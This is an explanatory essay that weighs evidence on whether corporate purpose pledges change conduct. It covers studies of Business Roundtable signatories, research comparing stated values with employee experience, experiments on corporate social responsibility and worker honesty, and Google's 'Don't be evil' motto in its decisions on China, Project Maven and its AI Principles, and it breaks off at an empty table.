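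In 2018, signatories were also about 20 percentage points more likely than their peers to receive a targeted subsidy, meaning a grant or tax break that a government awards to a particular company. Raghunandan and Rajgopal count this against the signatories because they think a company that pays for its own facilities treats its community better than one that has taxpayers pay. Others might see subsidies as payment for bringing jobs to a town. The subsidy database has patchy coverage after 2018, so the researchers could not test whether this changed after companies signed.

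Raghunandan and Rajgopal also report that signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as their peers. They seem to have misread their own regression, which estimates a difference of 4.4 in the natural logarithm of lobbying spending, not a ratio of 4.4. Many companies spend nothing on lobbying, and going from nothing to $1 million raises this logarithm by almost 14. The whole difference could therefore arise if the share of companies that lobby were about 32 percentage points higher among signatories, even if those signatories spent no more than other lobbying companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal do note that the gap is much smaller among companies that lobby. Signatories belong to a lobbying association, so it isn't surprising that they lobby more than other companies, and the gap did not change after they signed.

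Critics have also suspected that chief executives signed to protect themselves from their own shareholders. The evidence for this is mixed. Managers at signatory companies were more likely than those at peer companies to oppose shareholder proposals supported by the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no difference in chief executives' pay, board independence, or takeover defences and similar provisions that protect managers. Dammann and Lawrence found that companies with more of these provisions were less likely to sign, with each extra provision lowering the probability by roughly two to four percentage points.

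Signatories' profit margins and share returns were about the same as their peers', so they did not seem to be sacrificing stakeholders for higher returns.

### Tax, and studies with a longer follow-up

*Redefining Purpose* (El Ghoul, Guedhami and Jamshed, 2025) compared the Roundtable's companies with other listed American firms from 2004 to 2022, using difference-in-differences. It found that the Roundtable's companies did more to reduce their tax bills by legal or arguable methods, known as tax avoidance, and did not significantly change their behaviour after 2019. The Roundtable Statement doesn't mention tax, but a company that promises to support its communities might be expected to pay its share of the taxes that fund them.

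El Ghoul and colleagues have data for three full years after the Statement, one more than Raghunandan and Rajgopal had. Their data also cover a long period before it, so one odd year is unlikely to have produced the original gap. But large multinational companies have more ways to move profits between countries, so some of that gap may come from the kind of company that joins the Roundtable. The change after 2019 is the better test of the pledge, and their findings on that change are consistent with the results on penalties.

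*An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* also reports "very limited" evidence that other stakeholders of the Roundtable's companies became better off after 2019, while executives' pay rose significantly. The rise is hard to link to the pledge because Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that chief executives' pay at signatories did not change relative to their peers'.

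Jamshed's doctoral thesis, *Corporate Purpose, Tax Avoidance, Environment, and Social Accountability* (2026), tests whether the Roundtable's companies had more or fewer environmental and social incidents than matched companies after 2019, and whether the answer differs between industries and political settings. It uses media-reported incidents from RepRisk, a firm that records corporate controversies. The abstract gives no results, and the full text is under embargo until 30 April 2027. Media reports would usefully supplement penalty data because they can cover conduct that no agency has punished, although journalists also write more about famous companies.

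### Conduct during the pandemic

Tyler Wry, a management professor at the Wharton School, compared signatories of the Roundtable Statement with other S&P 500 companies during the first weeks of the pandemic. The Atlantic reported in August 2020 that Wry found signatories were almost 20% more likely to announce layoffs or furloughs, and less likely to donate to relief efforts or offer customers discounts.

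In September 2020, the consultancy KKS Advisors published a broader assessment of how large American and European companies had responded to the pandemic and to inequality. It found that signatories had done no better than the other companies.

These comparisons were quick, and the pandemic's uneven effect on industries could have distorted them. According to Dammann and Lawrence, chief executives of about 8% of listed transport and warehousing companies had signed by the end of 2021. The share was similar for hotels and restaurants, but only 3% in the information industry, which includes many software companies. If signatories in the S&P 500 were also concentrated in travel and hospitality, they would have laid off more people even if their managers were equally conscientious. Wry's result is therefore weak evidence that signatories were worse employers. Still, neither comparison showed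 any sign that the pledge protected workers when keeping them became expensive.

### Higher ratings for the same companies

Dammann and Lawrence used ESG scores from Refinitiv, a financial data company that grades companies' environmental, social and governance records. They chose the score categories closest to the Roundtable Statement's promises. They compared signatories with other listed companies, adjusting for assets, number of employees, debt, sales and profitability. Their samples, including signatories, contained 2,864 companies for 2019 and 2,739 for 2021.

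Signatories scored higher in every category in both 2019 and 2021. The table gives their lead in five of the seven categories, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Category | Signatories' lead in 2019 | Signatories' lead in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| Human rights | 12.5 | 8.9 |
| Resource use | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Community | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Product responsibility | 3.8 (not significant) | 3.5 (not significant) |

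Signatories also led in the two remaining categories, emissions and environmental innovation. Most of these results held in further checks, but some checks eliminated the 2021 leads in human rights and innovation. Company size accounts for much of the signatories' raw lead, which was about 38 points in the workforce category. Size may also account for much of the difference in penalties.

Dammann and Lawrence then asked whether signing predicted an improvement between 2019 and 2021. They found significantly larger gains for signatories in only two of the seven categories, community and workforce. The community result held in all their checks, but the workforce result reached the usual 5% level of significance in only two of them.

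Even the community result is hard to read as a change in conduct, because the signatories' average lead in that category fell slightly, from 6.7 points to 5.6. Their lead in the workforce category also fell. Raghunandan and Rajgopal likewise found that signatories had a higher overall Refinitiv score and that their lead narrowed after signing.

Signatories could show larger gains even as their lead shrank because Dammann and Lawrence measured percentage increases and adjusted for each company's 2019 score. In effect, they compared each signatory with other companies that started from the same score. The adjustment is reasonable, since a company that already scores 90 has little room to improve, but it can make a stable difference between the groups look like progress.

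Suppose signatories usually score about 70 and other companies about 50, with luck moving scores up or down each year. A non-signatory that scored 70 in 2019 probably had an unusually good year, and may fall to 65 by 2021. A signatory that scored 70 was at its normal level and will probably stay there. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, the signatory appears to have done 5 points better over the two years, although neither company has changed its conduct.

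Dammann and Lawrence could accept this explanation and still keep their main claim, that investors can learn something from the signature. In the example, an investor who sees two companies with a score of 70 can correctly predict that the signatory will score higher in two years. But that would be a selection effect, and the gains are poor evidence of a commitment effect.

### What the ratings measure

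Using their own balanced sample, Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher Refinitiv scores, even though the same companies had more penalties. The disagreement between the two studies is therefore probably not due to their statistical methods.

This can easily happen if ratings depend on what companies disclose. A company that publishes a safety policy, diversity figures and a long sustainability report may score higher than one that has equally safe factories but publishes nothing. In earlier work, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG scores rose with the amount a company voluntarily disclosed but were unrelated to its record of violations or its emissions. They cite two other studies that link scores to disclosure, and one whose results suggest that rating firms favoured companies with good press.

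Raghunandan and Rajgopal think companies with good ratings and bad compliance records may have signed partly because a public promise to serve stakeholders could encourage people to judge them by their ratings. They also suggest that signatories hoped to distract regulators, but they did not directly test either motive.

Dammann and Lawrence give two main answers to these criticisms. One is that even critics of ESG ratings have praised Refinitiv for trying to measure what companies do, while some competitors do little more than count words. The other is that many investors care about ratings, so a signature that predicts them is useful to those investors, whatever the ratings measure. They also adjusted for company size, since small companies may score badly only because they lack the staff to write reports.

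The second answer is sound for investors, but an employee wants to know whether the workplace is safe. Predicting a good workforce score helps the employee only if the score tracks safety. Adjusting for company size doesn't settle whether it does, because two companies of the same size can disclose very different amounts, and a company whose chief executive signs public statements may well publish more reports too.

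Penalties are also an incomplete measure. They count only the violations that an agency found and chose to punish, and they don't measure generous pay, good training or help for a local school, all of which the Roundtable Statement also covers. A company could be a better employer than most and still have more safety fines. But a company can't get rid of a fine by writing a better report, so penalties and measured emissions are more trustworthy evidence than the ratings on the harms they cover. The ratings cover more of what signatories promised, but they are weaker evidence that companies did it.

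The two studies agree most closely on the environment. Dammann and Lawrence found no significant improvement in signatories' scores for emissions, resource use or environmental innovation. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found none in environmental penalties or in emissions per dollar of revenue, even though the EPA was issuing fewer penalties each year, which should have improved signatories' records. The only exception is the fall in total emissions. The two pairs of researchers hold opposite views of the Statement, and one used ratings while the other used penalties. Neither the ratings' bias towards disclosure nor the gaps in the penalty records is therefore likely to explain why both failed to find an improvement.

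### Leaving Russia

Dammann and Lawrence also tested conduct without relying on ratings, by looking at how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They argue that leaving Russia was a plausible sign of commitment to values such as those in the Roundtable Statement, which include dignity and dealing ethically with suppliers. They used a Yale School of Management list that sorted companies into five groups at the end of 2022, from those "digging in" to those that had withdrawn completely.

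Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to have withdrawn from Russia. The difference is small, presumably because most of the more than 4,000 companies in the analysis had no Russian business to leave. Large international companies were more likely both to sign the Statement and to have operations in Russia, which could also explain the difference. Dammann and Lawrence therefore repeated the test on only the companies in the Yale list, and signatories were still significantly more likely to withdraw.

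The result was less robust when companies that had suspended or scaled back their business were also counted. Signatories were then no longer significantly more likely to have acted in every version of the test, and the difference was not significant among companies on the Yale list. One could argue in the signatories' favour that complete withdrawal is the best sign of sincerity because it is the most expensive response. But the size of the effect also depends heavily on the statistical model, and the estimates from a simpler model ranged from 10 to 33 percentage points.

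This is the best evidence in either study that signing predicted a costly action. But it concerns a single decision, in a crisis that nobody had in mind in 2019, and sanctions and public pressure also gave companies reasons to leave. It doesn't show that the pledge caused any company to withdraw, since a chief executive who cares about human rights may be more likely both to sign and to leave.

### Share prices

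If investors had expected the Roundtable Statement to change how companies were run, signatories' shares should have moved when it came out. Both pairs of researchers tested this by calculating abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements don't explain.

Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories' shares outperformed those of other companies by 0.5 to 0.7% over 19 and 20 August 2019, a highly significant result by the usual standards. They then ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for all the other trading days in 2019, when there was no Statement to react to. They found significant "effects" at least as large on 9% of those days. A reliable test at the same significance level should give a false positive on about 1% of days.

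The false alarms probably arise because signatories' shares tend to move together. Nearly all signatories are very large companies, so most of their shares will rise on a day when investors prefer large companies. The test treats them as well over a hundred separate pieces of evidence when they are closer to a handful. When Dammann and Lawrence instead compared the daily returns of one portfolio of signatories and one of the other companies, the effect was no longer significant. They concluded that the share-price result was not convincing evidence against the view that the Statement was cheap talk.

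Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant share price reaction over two days or over five. They found a positive reaction over nearly four weeks, but other news could easily have affected prices in that time. Trading volume was not unusual in any of the three periods.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the lack of market reaction as a sign that investors, too, regarded the Statement as empty talk. Investors might instead have thought that the costs of treating employees better would roughly equal the benefits. Raghunandan and Rajgopal reply that investors were unlikely to all agree on this, and that disagreement would have increased trading. A simpler possibility is that investors believed the Roundtable's president, who said that most signatories already ran their companies this way. In that case there was no news to react to, whether or not the signatories were sincere.

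Dammann and Lawrence add that share prices should have fallen if investors had expected managers to use the Statement to enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. That is fair, but the test could not distinguish a half-percent rise from ordinary daily price movements, and a half-percent fall would have been just as hard to detect.

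## Published values, employees' experience and workplace experiments

A chief executive who promises to deal fairly with customers or invest in employees depends on thousands of other people to keep that promise. Penalties and ratings describe a company's overall conduct, but they don't show whether its stated purpose reached its employees. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing companies' published values with what employees report, and by running experiments in which only some workers hear about their employer's good works.

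### Values on company websites

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, collected the values that S&P 500 companies listed on their websites in 2011. Of these companies, 85% listed at least one value. The researchers sorted the 50 most common terms into nine groups, so that "honesty" and "do the right thing" both counted as integrity. About 80% of companies advertised innovation, 70% integrity and 70% respect.

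They then tested whether companies that advertised integrity did better than those that didn't, after adjusting for revenue and industry. One measure was Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets. It averaged about 2 in the S&P 500. The margins of error in the table are calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Outcome | Companies | Difference where the website lists integrity | 95% margin of error |
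|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin's q | 497 | −0.09 | ±0.25 |
| Profit as a share of sales (percentage points) | 500 | +2 (not significant) | about ±2 |
| Customer satisfaction (0 to 100) | 106 | +3.1 | ±2.0 |
| Shareholder class actions since 1995 | 165 | +0.10 | ±0.20 |

Only the difference in customer satisfaction is statistically significant. In the abstract of the published 2015 article, Guiso and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant", which is too sweeping. Customer satisfaction is the only one of the table's four outcomes that measures how anyone other than shareholders fared, so it matters most to a reader interested in promises to outsiders. Guiso and colleagues suggest that companies may write their values mainly for customers. But companies with satisfied customers may also be keener to advertise their integrity, and the result covers only 106 companies.

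The lack of a link between published values and market value is limited evidence that the values don't affect conduct, because a company that kept an expensive promise to its suppliers might be worth no more than one that broke it.

In an early draft of *The Value of Corporate Values*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) compared which values 197 S&P 500 companies advertised with how employees rated their workplace on the same subjects in a survey. For safety, for instance, employees rated the statement "This is a physically safe place to work". Whether a company advertised a value had no correlation with how its employees rated it on that subject.

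Managers' ratings didn't match the values on company websites either. If those values had guided managers but hadn't reached the employees below them, managers' ratings should have matched better than everyone else's. The websites did reflect some of what companies did, since those that spent more on research and development were more likely to advertise innovation. But they apparently carried very little information about what it was like to work there.

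### Official values and 1.2 million reviews

Sull, Turconi and Sull published a larger comparison, *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020. They compared the official values of 444 large organisations with more than 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers.

The researchers gave each value less weight the more values a company listed. Innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which had four core values, but 5% at Quicken Loans, which had 19. To measure how well a company lived up to a value, they calculated what share of the reviews mentioning it were positive. They then ranked companies within their industries on both measures.

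All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity). Sull and his co-authors conclude that there is no correlation between what companies emphasise and what employees experience, but they report in an endnote that the positive correlations for agility, innovation and respect were statistically significant. With 444 companies, a correlation of about 0.12 is significant at the 1% level, yet it would explain less than 2% of the variation between companies.

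The article also notes that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their values before their scandals. These cases are weaker evidence against published values than they seem, because about 65% of the companies that publish values list integrity. Most scandals would therefore happen at such companies even if listing it had no effect on conduct.

Neither comparison shows that publishing values has no effect, because a company may publish a value where it has a problem. Deutsche Bank told employees that living by its values would help restore the trust it had lost in the financial crisis. Suppose a bank starts with less integrity than its rivals, and publishing integrity as a value brings it up to average. A later comparison would show no correlation between publishing the value and integrity, even though publishing it had worked. Ruling this out would require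 employees' ratings from before and after publication.

Employees are also better placed to judge some promises than others. A warehouse worker can judge whether managers respect the staff, but probably not whether the company pays its overseas suppliers fairly.

### Integrity as employees judge it

Guiso and colleagues found a clearer pattern in employees' opinions than on company websites. They used the Great Place to Work Institute's surveys of staff at companies applying for Fortune's list of the best employers. Employees of 679 companies rated statements including "Management's actions match its words" from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true).

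Companies whose employees rated this statement higher had higher market values. Companies with ratings one standard deviation above average, or a quarter of a point on the scale, had a Tobin's q between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation higher.

That range is wide because of the halo effect, in which contented employees give high marks to everything. To remove it, the researchers adjusted for employees' ratings of a second statement that should have little to do with integrity, either that their workplace was physically safe or that they could be themselves there. The link to market value was significant with either adjustment. The links to profit margins and to lower union membership were significant only with the second, and the link to job applications per vacancy changed from negative to positive. Of these links, only the one to market value deserves much confidence.

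The survey statement "Management's actions match its words" comes close to measuring whether a company keeps its promises. But employees presumably judge it by promises about pay, hours and promotion, and a company could keep those while misleading its customers.

Listed companies scored about 0.12 points lower on this statement than similar private ones, nearly half a standard deviation. Guiso and colleagues suggest that pressure from the stock market leads managers to underinvest in integrity because the costs of integrity come before its benefits. They could follow only two companies through a stock market listing. The rating fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

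### Purpose that employees feel

Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim used the same institute's surveys to measure purpose itself in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), with a sample of 456,666 employees of 429 listed companies from 2006 to 2011. They averaged employees' ratings of four statements: that their work had a special meaning and was more than a job, that they felt good about what the company did for its community, that they were proud of what they achieved together, and that they were proud to tell people where they worked.

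None of these four statements mentions an official purpose. A nurse might agree with all of them without having read the hospital's mission statement, or with none despite knowing it by heart. Executives can announce a purpose quickly, but employees' sense of purpose depends on their jobs, their managers and what they see the company do.

The sense of purpose was strongest among executives and weakest among hourly workers. ProMarket (2021), summarizing this research, also describes a sense of purpose that weakens as rank falls. Executives who judge by their own enthusiasm will therefore tend to overestimate how widely employees share the company's purpose.

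After adjusting for the halo effect, Gartenberg and colleagues found no evidence that companies whose employees felt more purpose performed better. They then grouped survey questions that employees tended to answer alike, and found that purpose came in two combinations. In some companies it went with camaraderie, where employees had fun and felt like a family. In others it went with clarity, where employees agreed with statements such as "Management makes its expectations clear".

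Only purpose combined with clarity predicted better performance. Companies in the top tenth on this measure had a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher than companies in the bottom tenth, where the average across all companies was 10%. The researchers had not predicted this result and found it only after the simpler measure had failed to predict performance. They used stricter significance tests because they had tried two combinations.

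The paper also covers share prices in the following year. A portfolio of companies that scored high on purpose and clarity beat the return expected for its risk by 6.9% a year, but this was significant only at the 10% level. When only middle managers' answers were used, the figure was 7.6% and significant at the 5% level. The paper's text describes the portfolio as the top fifth of companies, but a table note describes it as the top half, so it's unclear how selective an investor would have had to be.

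### Which causes which

Employees may work better because they believe in what they are doing. But people also take pride in working for a successful company, and a profitable company can more easily give them what they need. One of the statements used to measure clarity was "I am given the resources and equipment to do my job", which is easier to agree with when the company has had a good year.

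When Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for the previous year's profitability, the link between purpose with clarity and profitability disappeared. They acknowledge that this may mean performance produces the sense of purpose, rather than the reverse. The link to Tobin's q remained after a similar adjustment but shrank by about three-quarters.

Their best argument that purpose improves performance, rather than the reverse, is that the link appeared among middle managers and salaried professionals. They reason that if success were producing the sense of purpose, the link should be strongest among senior executives and sales staff, whose pay depends most directly on results. They found no link in either group. In a smaller test on 29 companies that took part in all six years, a company's performance also rose when its purpose and clarity rose. That rules out fixed differences between companies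 as the explanation, but a good new chief executive could still have improved both.

Even proof of an effect on profit and share prices would not show that companies treat outsiders better. Gartenberg and colleagues define purpose as a goal beyond profit that need not benefit society, so employees could feel a strong sense of purpose while making a product that harms its users.

### Telling workers about an employer's good works

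Experiments can show the direction of cause because researchers decide at random who hears about a company's good works. In 2017, List and Momeni reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* that such news made workers behave worse.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which researchers hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. The researchers paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating easy. Workers could take the money and leave, or report that a readable image was unreadable. Some workers also learned that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes.

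Among workers who heard about the donation, 20% more cheated (for example, 24 in every 100 instead of 20). The increase was 30% when the message described the donation as made on the workers' behalf. In a second experiment, the researchers moved part of the wage into the donation. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage and by 53% when they moved 29%, although lower pay may itself have made people more willing to cheat. The version published in 2021 covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a main increase of 24%.

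Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, ran an experiment on the same marketplace and got the opposite result. They paid workers to make market research calls and report what happened. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could see which calls workers had made. Workers who had read about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honour code reduced misreporting by 0.54 calls, but neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

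### Moral licensing

List and Momeni attribute their result to moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. Engel and Szech, in *A little good is good enough*, apply the same idea to shopping, where a customer who chooses a product that meets one ethical standard may care less about the others.

A company's donation can have this effect only if employees feel that the good deed is partly theirs. Burbano and Chiles point out that in the 2017 draft the main results were significant only when the message included the words "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". That fits the theory, but it limits how far the findings apply to ordinary companies, which rarely describe their donations this way. In the later version, List and Momeni describe their results more cautiously as "consonant with" moral licensing.

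Burbano and Chiles also surveyed about 200 full-time employees about an imaginary employer. Those who read about its good works were no more likely to feel that they were doing good themselves. Many felt worse about lying to it, and those who did feel they were doing good said they were less likely to misreport. In the experiment with real calls, however, workers who said they volunteered for charities cheated more. That fits moral licensing by a person's own good deeds, but the volunteering was self-reported, and volunteers may have differed from other workers in other ways.

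Pressure may matter too. Chicago Booth Review describes research in China and the United States by Sam Yam and three others, who found that helping colleagues made people feel entitled only when they helped because of outside pressure. Overall, there is some evidence that people treat their own good deeds as permission to behave badly, but little that a company's good works generally make its staff less honest.

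A more worrying possibility is that executives who sign a pledge then feel free to cut corners. None of these experiments tested executives, and the Roundtable signatories' higher rate of penalties doesn't support the idea because their rate was already higher before they signed.

### Motives and recruitment

Workers also respond to why they think a company is doing good. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2018) argue that charitable incentives can backfire when workers think the company is using them to make money. According to Chicago Booth Review, they asked 3,000 temporary workers to write advertising slogans and then to write more. Without a donation, 61% completed the second round, compared with 52% when the employer offered one to Doctors Without Borders. Making the donation depend on the extra work reduced the number who finished by a further 6%.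 This is a problem for companies that tell shareholders their pledges are good for profits, since employees can read those statements too.

The most favourable results come from recruitment. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real data-entry business. They told some of more than 1,100 job seekers that the work would help underprivileged children, and offered some $15 an hour and others $11. Mentioning the children raised interest in the job by 26%, almost as much as the 33% from the higher wage. People hired after being told about the children also worked faster and for longer.

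The message attracted different workers, which may explain some of that improvement. It was also about the job itself, which makes it more specific than a general statement that a company serves society. But the result supports the idea that a stated purpose can change who works for a company.

Employees don't necessarily gain from their employer's purpose pledge. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) found in experiments on online job markets that people asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility. A company could therefore profit from a pledge by paying lower wages, even if the pledge promised fair pay.

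### A workshop on employees' own purpose

Most of these experiments used temporary workers with no history at the company. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning at Work*, instead studied 2,976 white-collar employees of a consumer-goods multinational over two years. The company offered a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose", and the researchers randomised when employees could take it.

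The one-day workshop took place in 14 countries. Participants reflected on turning points in their lives and how these related to their present work. Ashraf and colleagues report that performance rose because low performers either improved or left the company. Employees who were well paid but found little meaning in their work also tended to leave. An earlier draft from February 2024 put the increase in pay at 4%.

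Part of the gain in performance thus came from weak performers leaving, which raises the average even if nobody else works any better. The study is still the best evidence in this group that a sense of purpose can change conduct, because it combines random assignment with ordinary jobs and a long follow-up.

The experiment described in Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* is poor evidence for purpose pledges, because participants reflected on their own purpose and not the company's. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, calls the method "bottom-up instead of top-down" in the article, whereas a chief executive's public statement is top-down. The researchers also tracked how employees performed, not how the company treated customers or communities. An announced purpose could still affect outsiders if employees took it seriously enough to challenge their managers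 with it, as Google's staff did with the company's motto.

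## Google's "Don't be evil" and the decisions that tested it

Google's staff have cited "Don't be evil" to managers in disputes over drones and immigration enforcement, and the company has sometimes backed down. The motto is a useful case because Google published it in a stock market filing and a code of conduct, so outsiders can compare each version of the wording with what the company was doing at the time.

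### From whiteboards to the code of conduct

Most accounts credit the phrase to two early employees, Paul Buchheit and Amit Patel. It was on every whiteboard in the company's first years, according to a book by Randall Stross cited in Connecticut Public's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* (2021). Buchheit later recalled suggesting it at a meeting about company values, partly as a dig at competitors that he thought exploited their users.

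Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made the phrase a public promise on 29 April 2004, when they filed for the company's share offering. Their letter to investors, *An owners manual for Google's shareholders*, has a section headed "Don't be evil", where they wrote that a company doing good in the world would serve its shareholders better in the long term, even if it had to "forgo some short term gains". That is compatible with shareholder primacy, since the founders expected shareholders to benefit in the long term. The section also makes narrower promises that an outsider could check, such as accepting no payment for placement in search results and labelling all advertisements clearly.

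Page and Brin explained in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that the shares they and other insiders held carried ten votes each, while new investors' shares carried one. Executives and directors would control 61.4% of the votes. The founders presented this as a way to ensure Google met its "responsibility to the world". It also meant that outside shareholders could not have outvoted insiders on the decisions that followed.

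Google later built its code of conduct around the motto. In an older preface, Google called the code one of the ways it put "Don't be evil" into practice, and explained that the motto also meant "doing the right thing more generally", by following the law, acting honourably and treating each other with respect. When Alphabet became Google's parent company in 2015, it adopted "do the right thing" as its own wording (Fortune, 2024). Alphabet had in effect kept the explanation and left out the motto, while Google's own code still had both.

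In spring 2018 Google removed the motto from the preface to its code of conduct, which now describes the code as a way to put "Google's values" into practice. Search Engine Journal counted four uses of "evil" before the edit and one after. The revised code was dated 5 April 2018 and still ended with the motto, according to BetaNews' *Google quietly relegates 'Don't be evil' from its Code of Conduct* (2018). Google gave no public reason for the change.

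Google never dropped its motto, despite the common claim that it did. In the last line of its current code of conduct, dated 17 January 2024, Google still tells employees "don't be evil" and asks them to speak up if they see something that isn't right. Connecticut Public found the phrase in a 2020 version and mistakenly assumed that Google had removed it and later put it back.

The motto lost its prominence in Google's code of conduct, but its position there was a poor guide to how the company behaved. Google began censoring search results in China while the motto headed the code, and it gave up a controversial military contract within weeks of moving the motto to the end.

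### Into China, out again, and nearly back

In January 2006 Google opened Google.cn, a search site that left out results the Chinese government wanted hidden. Chinese users could already try the uncensored Google.com, but the country's filters made it slow and often unavailable. Google conceded that censorship compromised its mission but argued that offering no usable service to so many people would compromise it more. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said at Davos that the company had used an "evil scale" and judged staying out to be the worse evil. Google also told users when it had removed results, and it kept its email and blogging services out of China so it wouldn't have to hand over users' data.

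At a congressional hearing that February, legislators cited the motto in criticising the company. Both sides could use it because Google had never explained how to weigh one evil against another. The Roundtable had raised the same objection in 1997 to balancing stakeholders' interests. The founders' letter did not settle the question either. Page and Brin had written that a good society needs "abundant, free and unbiased access" to information, and a censored site would have provided abundant and free access but not unbiased access. Google also had a commercial interest in entering China, where the market was growing quickly and a local rival, Baidu, was already ahead. That interest probably decided the matter, although the argument about serving Chinese users was a serious one.

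Google reversed the decision four years later. On 12 January 2010 its chief legal officer, David Drummond, announced that hackers in China had stolen some of the company's intellectual property and had tried to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. He wrote that Google was no longer willing to censor its results. In March it began sending visitors to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

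Google's decision to leave China looks most like a company sacrificing revenue for its principles. Press reports at the time described Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, as the main advocate of leaving and Schmidt as more inclined to stay. A founder with strong views and a large block of votes could choose to give up a market. But Google had censored its results for four years before the cyberattack, so the attack seems to have triggered the decision. The immediate cost was also modest, because Google had only about a third of Chinese searches and earned a small part of its revenue there. It mostly gave up future growth.

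By 2017 Google was working on a return to China. In August 2018 The Intercept published details from leaked documents about Project Dragonfly, a censored search app for Android phones that would block results about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness and a say in ethical reviews. They pointed out that Google had continued Dragonfly even after adopting ethical principles for AI that June. Sundar Pichai, who had become chief executive in 2015, defended the project as an experiment and said the app could answer more than 99% of queries. His defense was similar to Google's argument for entering China in 2006.

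Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China, and another executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. It's hard to say which pressure led Google to end it. Besides the staff protest, the US vice president had publicly called for an end to Dragonfly, and Google's privacy staff had objected to how its engineers were collecting Chinese search data. Beijing's approval was also uncertain. All the public opposition depended on the leak, however, because most employees had not known the project existed.

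### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google's best-known retreat under pressure from its staff was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. They cited the motto in the letter as one of the things that set Google apart from other contractors. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review. Some employees then resigned, dozens according to Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, but only several according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

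In early June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract. Staff pressure seems to have caused this, since neither the government nor investors were asking Google to leave. The contract was small by Google's standards, although leaked emails showed that managers had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year.

On 7 June Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which he called "concrete standards". They set out seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application Google would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

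These exclusions were far more specific than the motto, but they might not have ruled out Maven. The main purpose of a program that labels objects in drone footage is analysis, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. In 2024, the list of exclusions in Google's *AI Principles* also ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

Google's AI Principles did affect at least one decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Because Google lacked those certifications and observers had expected Amazon to win, it is hard to know how much Google gave up by withdrawing.

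### Employees who took the motto to court

In November 2019 Google fired Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman, Paul Duke and Laurence Berland, who had protested against its work for US Customs and Border Protection. Google said it fired them for "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies, and they denied leaking confidential documents. Rivers, Waldman and Duke sued in a California state court two years later. They had signed conduct rules containing "Don't be evil" when they joined, and they argued that they were doing what those rules required when they protested.

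The three sued for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, which forbids either party from undermining what the other was meant to get from the contract. According to ABA Journal's *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code*, they said they had found their information in material open to all employees. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that if Google could fire people for ignoring the motto, the motto "must have meaning". She told Connecticut Public that juries interpret vague contract terms all the time.

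That is a fair reply to the objection that "evil" is too vague. A harder question was whether a rule about how employees should behave is also a promise by the company about its own business. Google's code covers board members as well as staff, which helps the employees' case a little, but the penalties in it are for individuals.

No court answered the question, because the workers settled with Google on undisclosed terms and the state lawsuit was dismissed, as Dave and Love reported for Reuters in March 2022. The settlement also closed a case before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The board had written that Google "arguably violated" the law by firing the three. Google said in a statement carried by KYMA that it was pleased to avoid years of litigation and had always supported employees' right to speak about working conditions.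 The labour case had gone to trial in August 2021, months before the three workers sued over the motto, so labour law probably gave them more leverage than the motto did.

### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its list of exclusions with three general tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The table compares the old exclusions with *Responsible AI*, the text in which Google announced the change.

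| Subject | Exclusions before the change | Announcement of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
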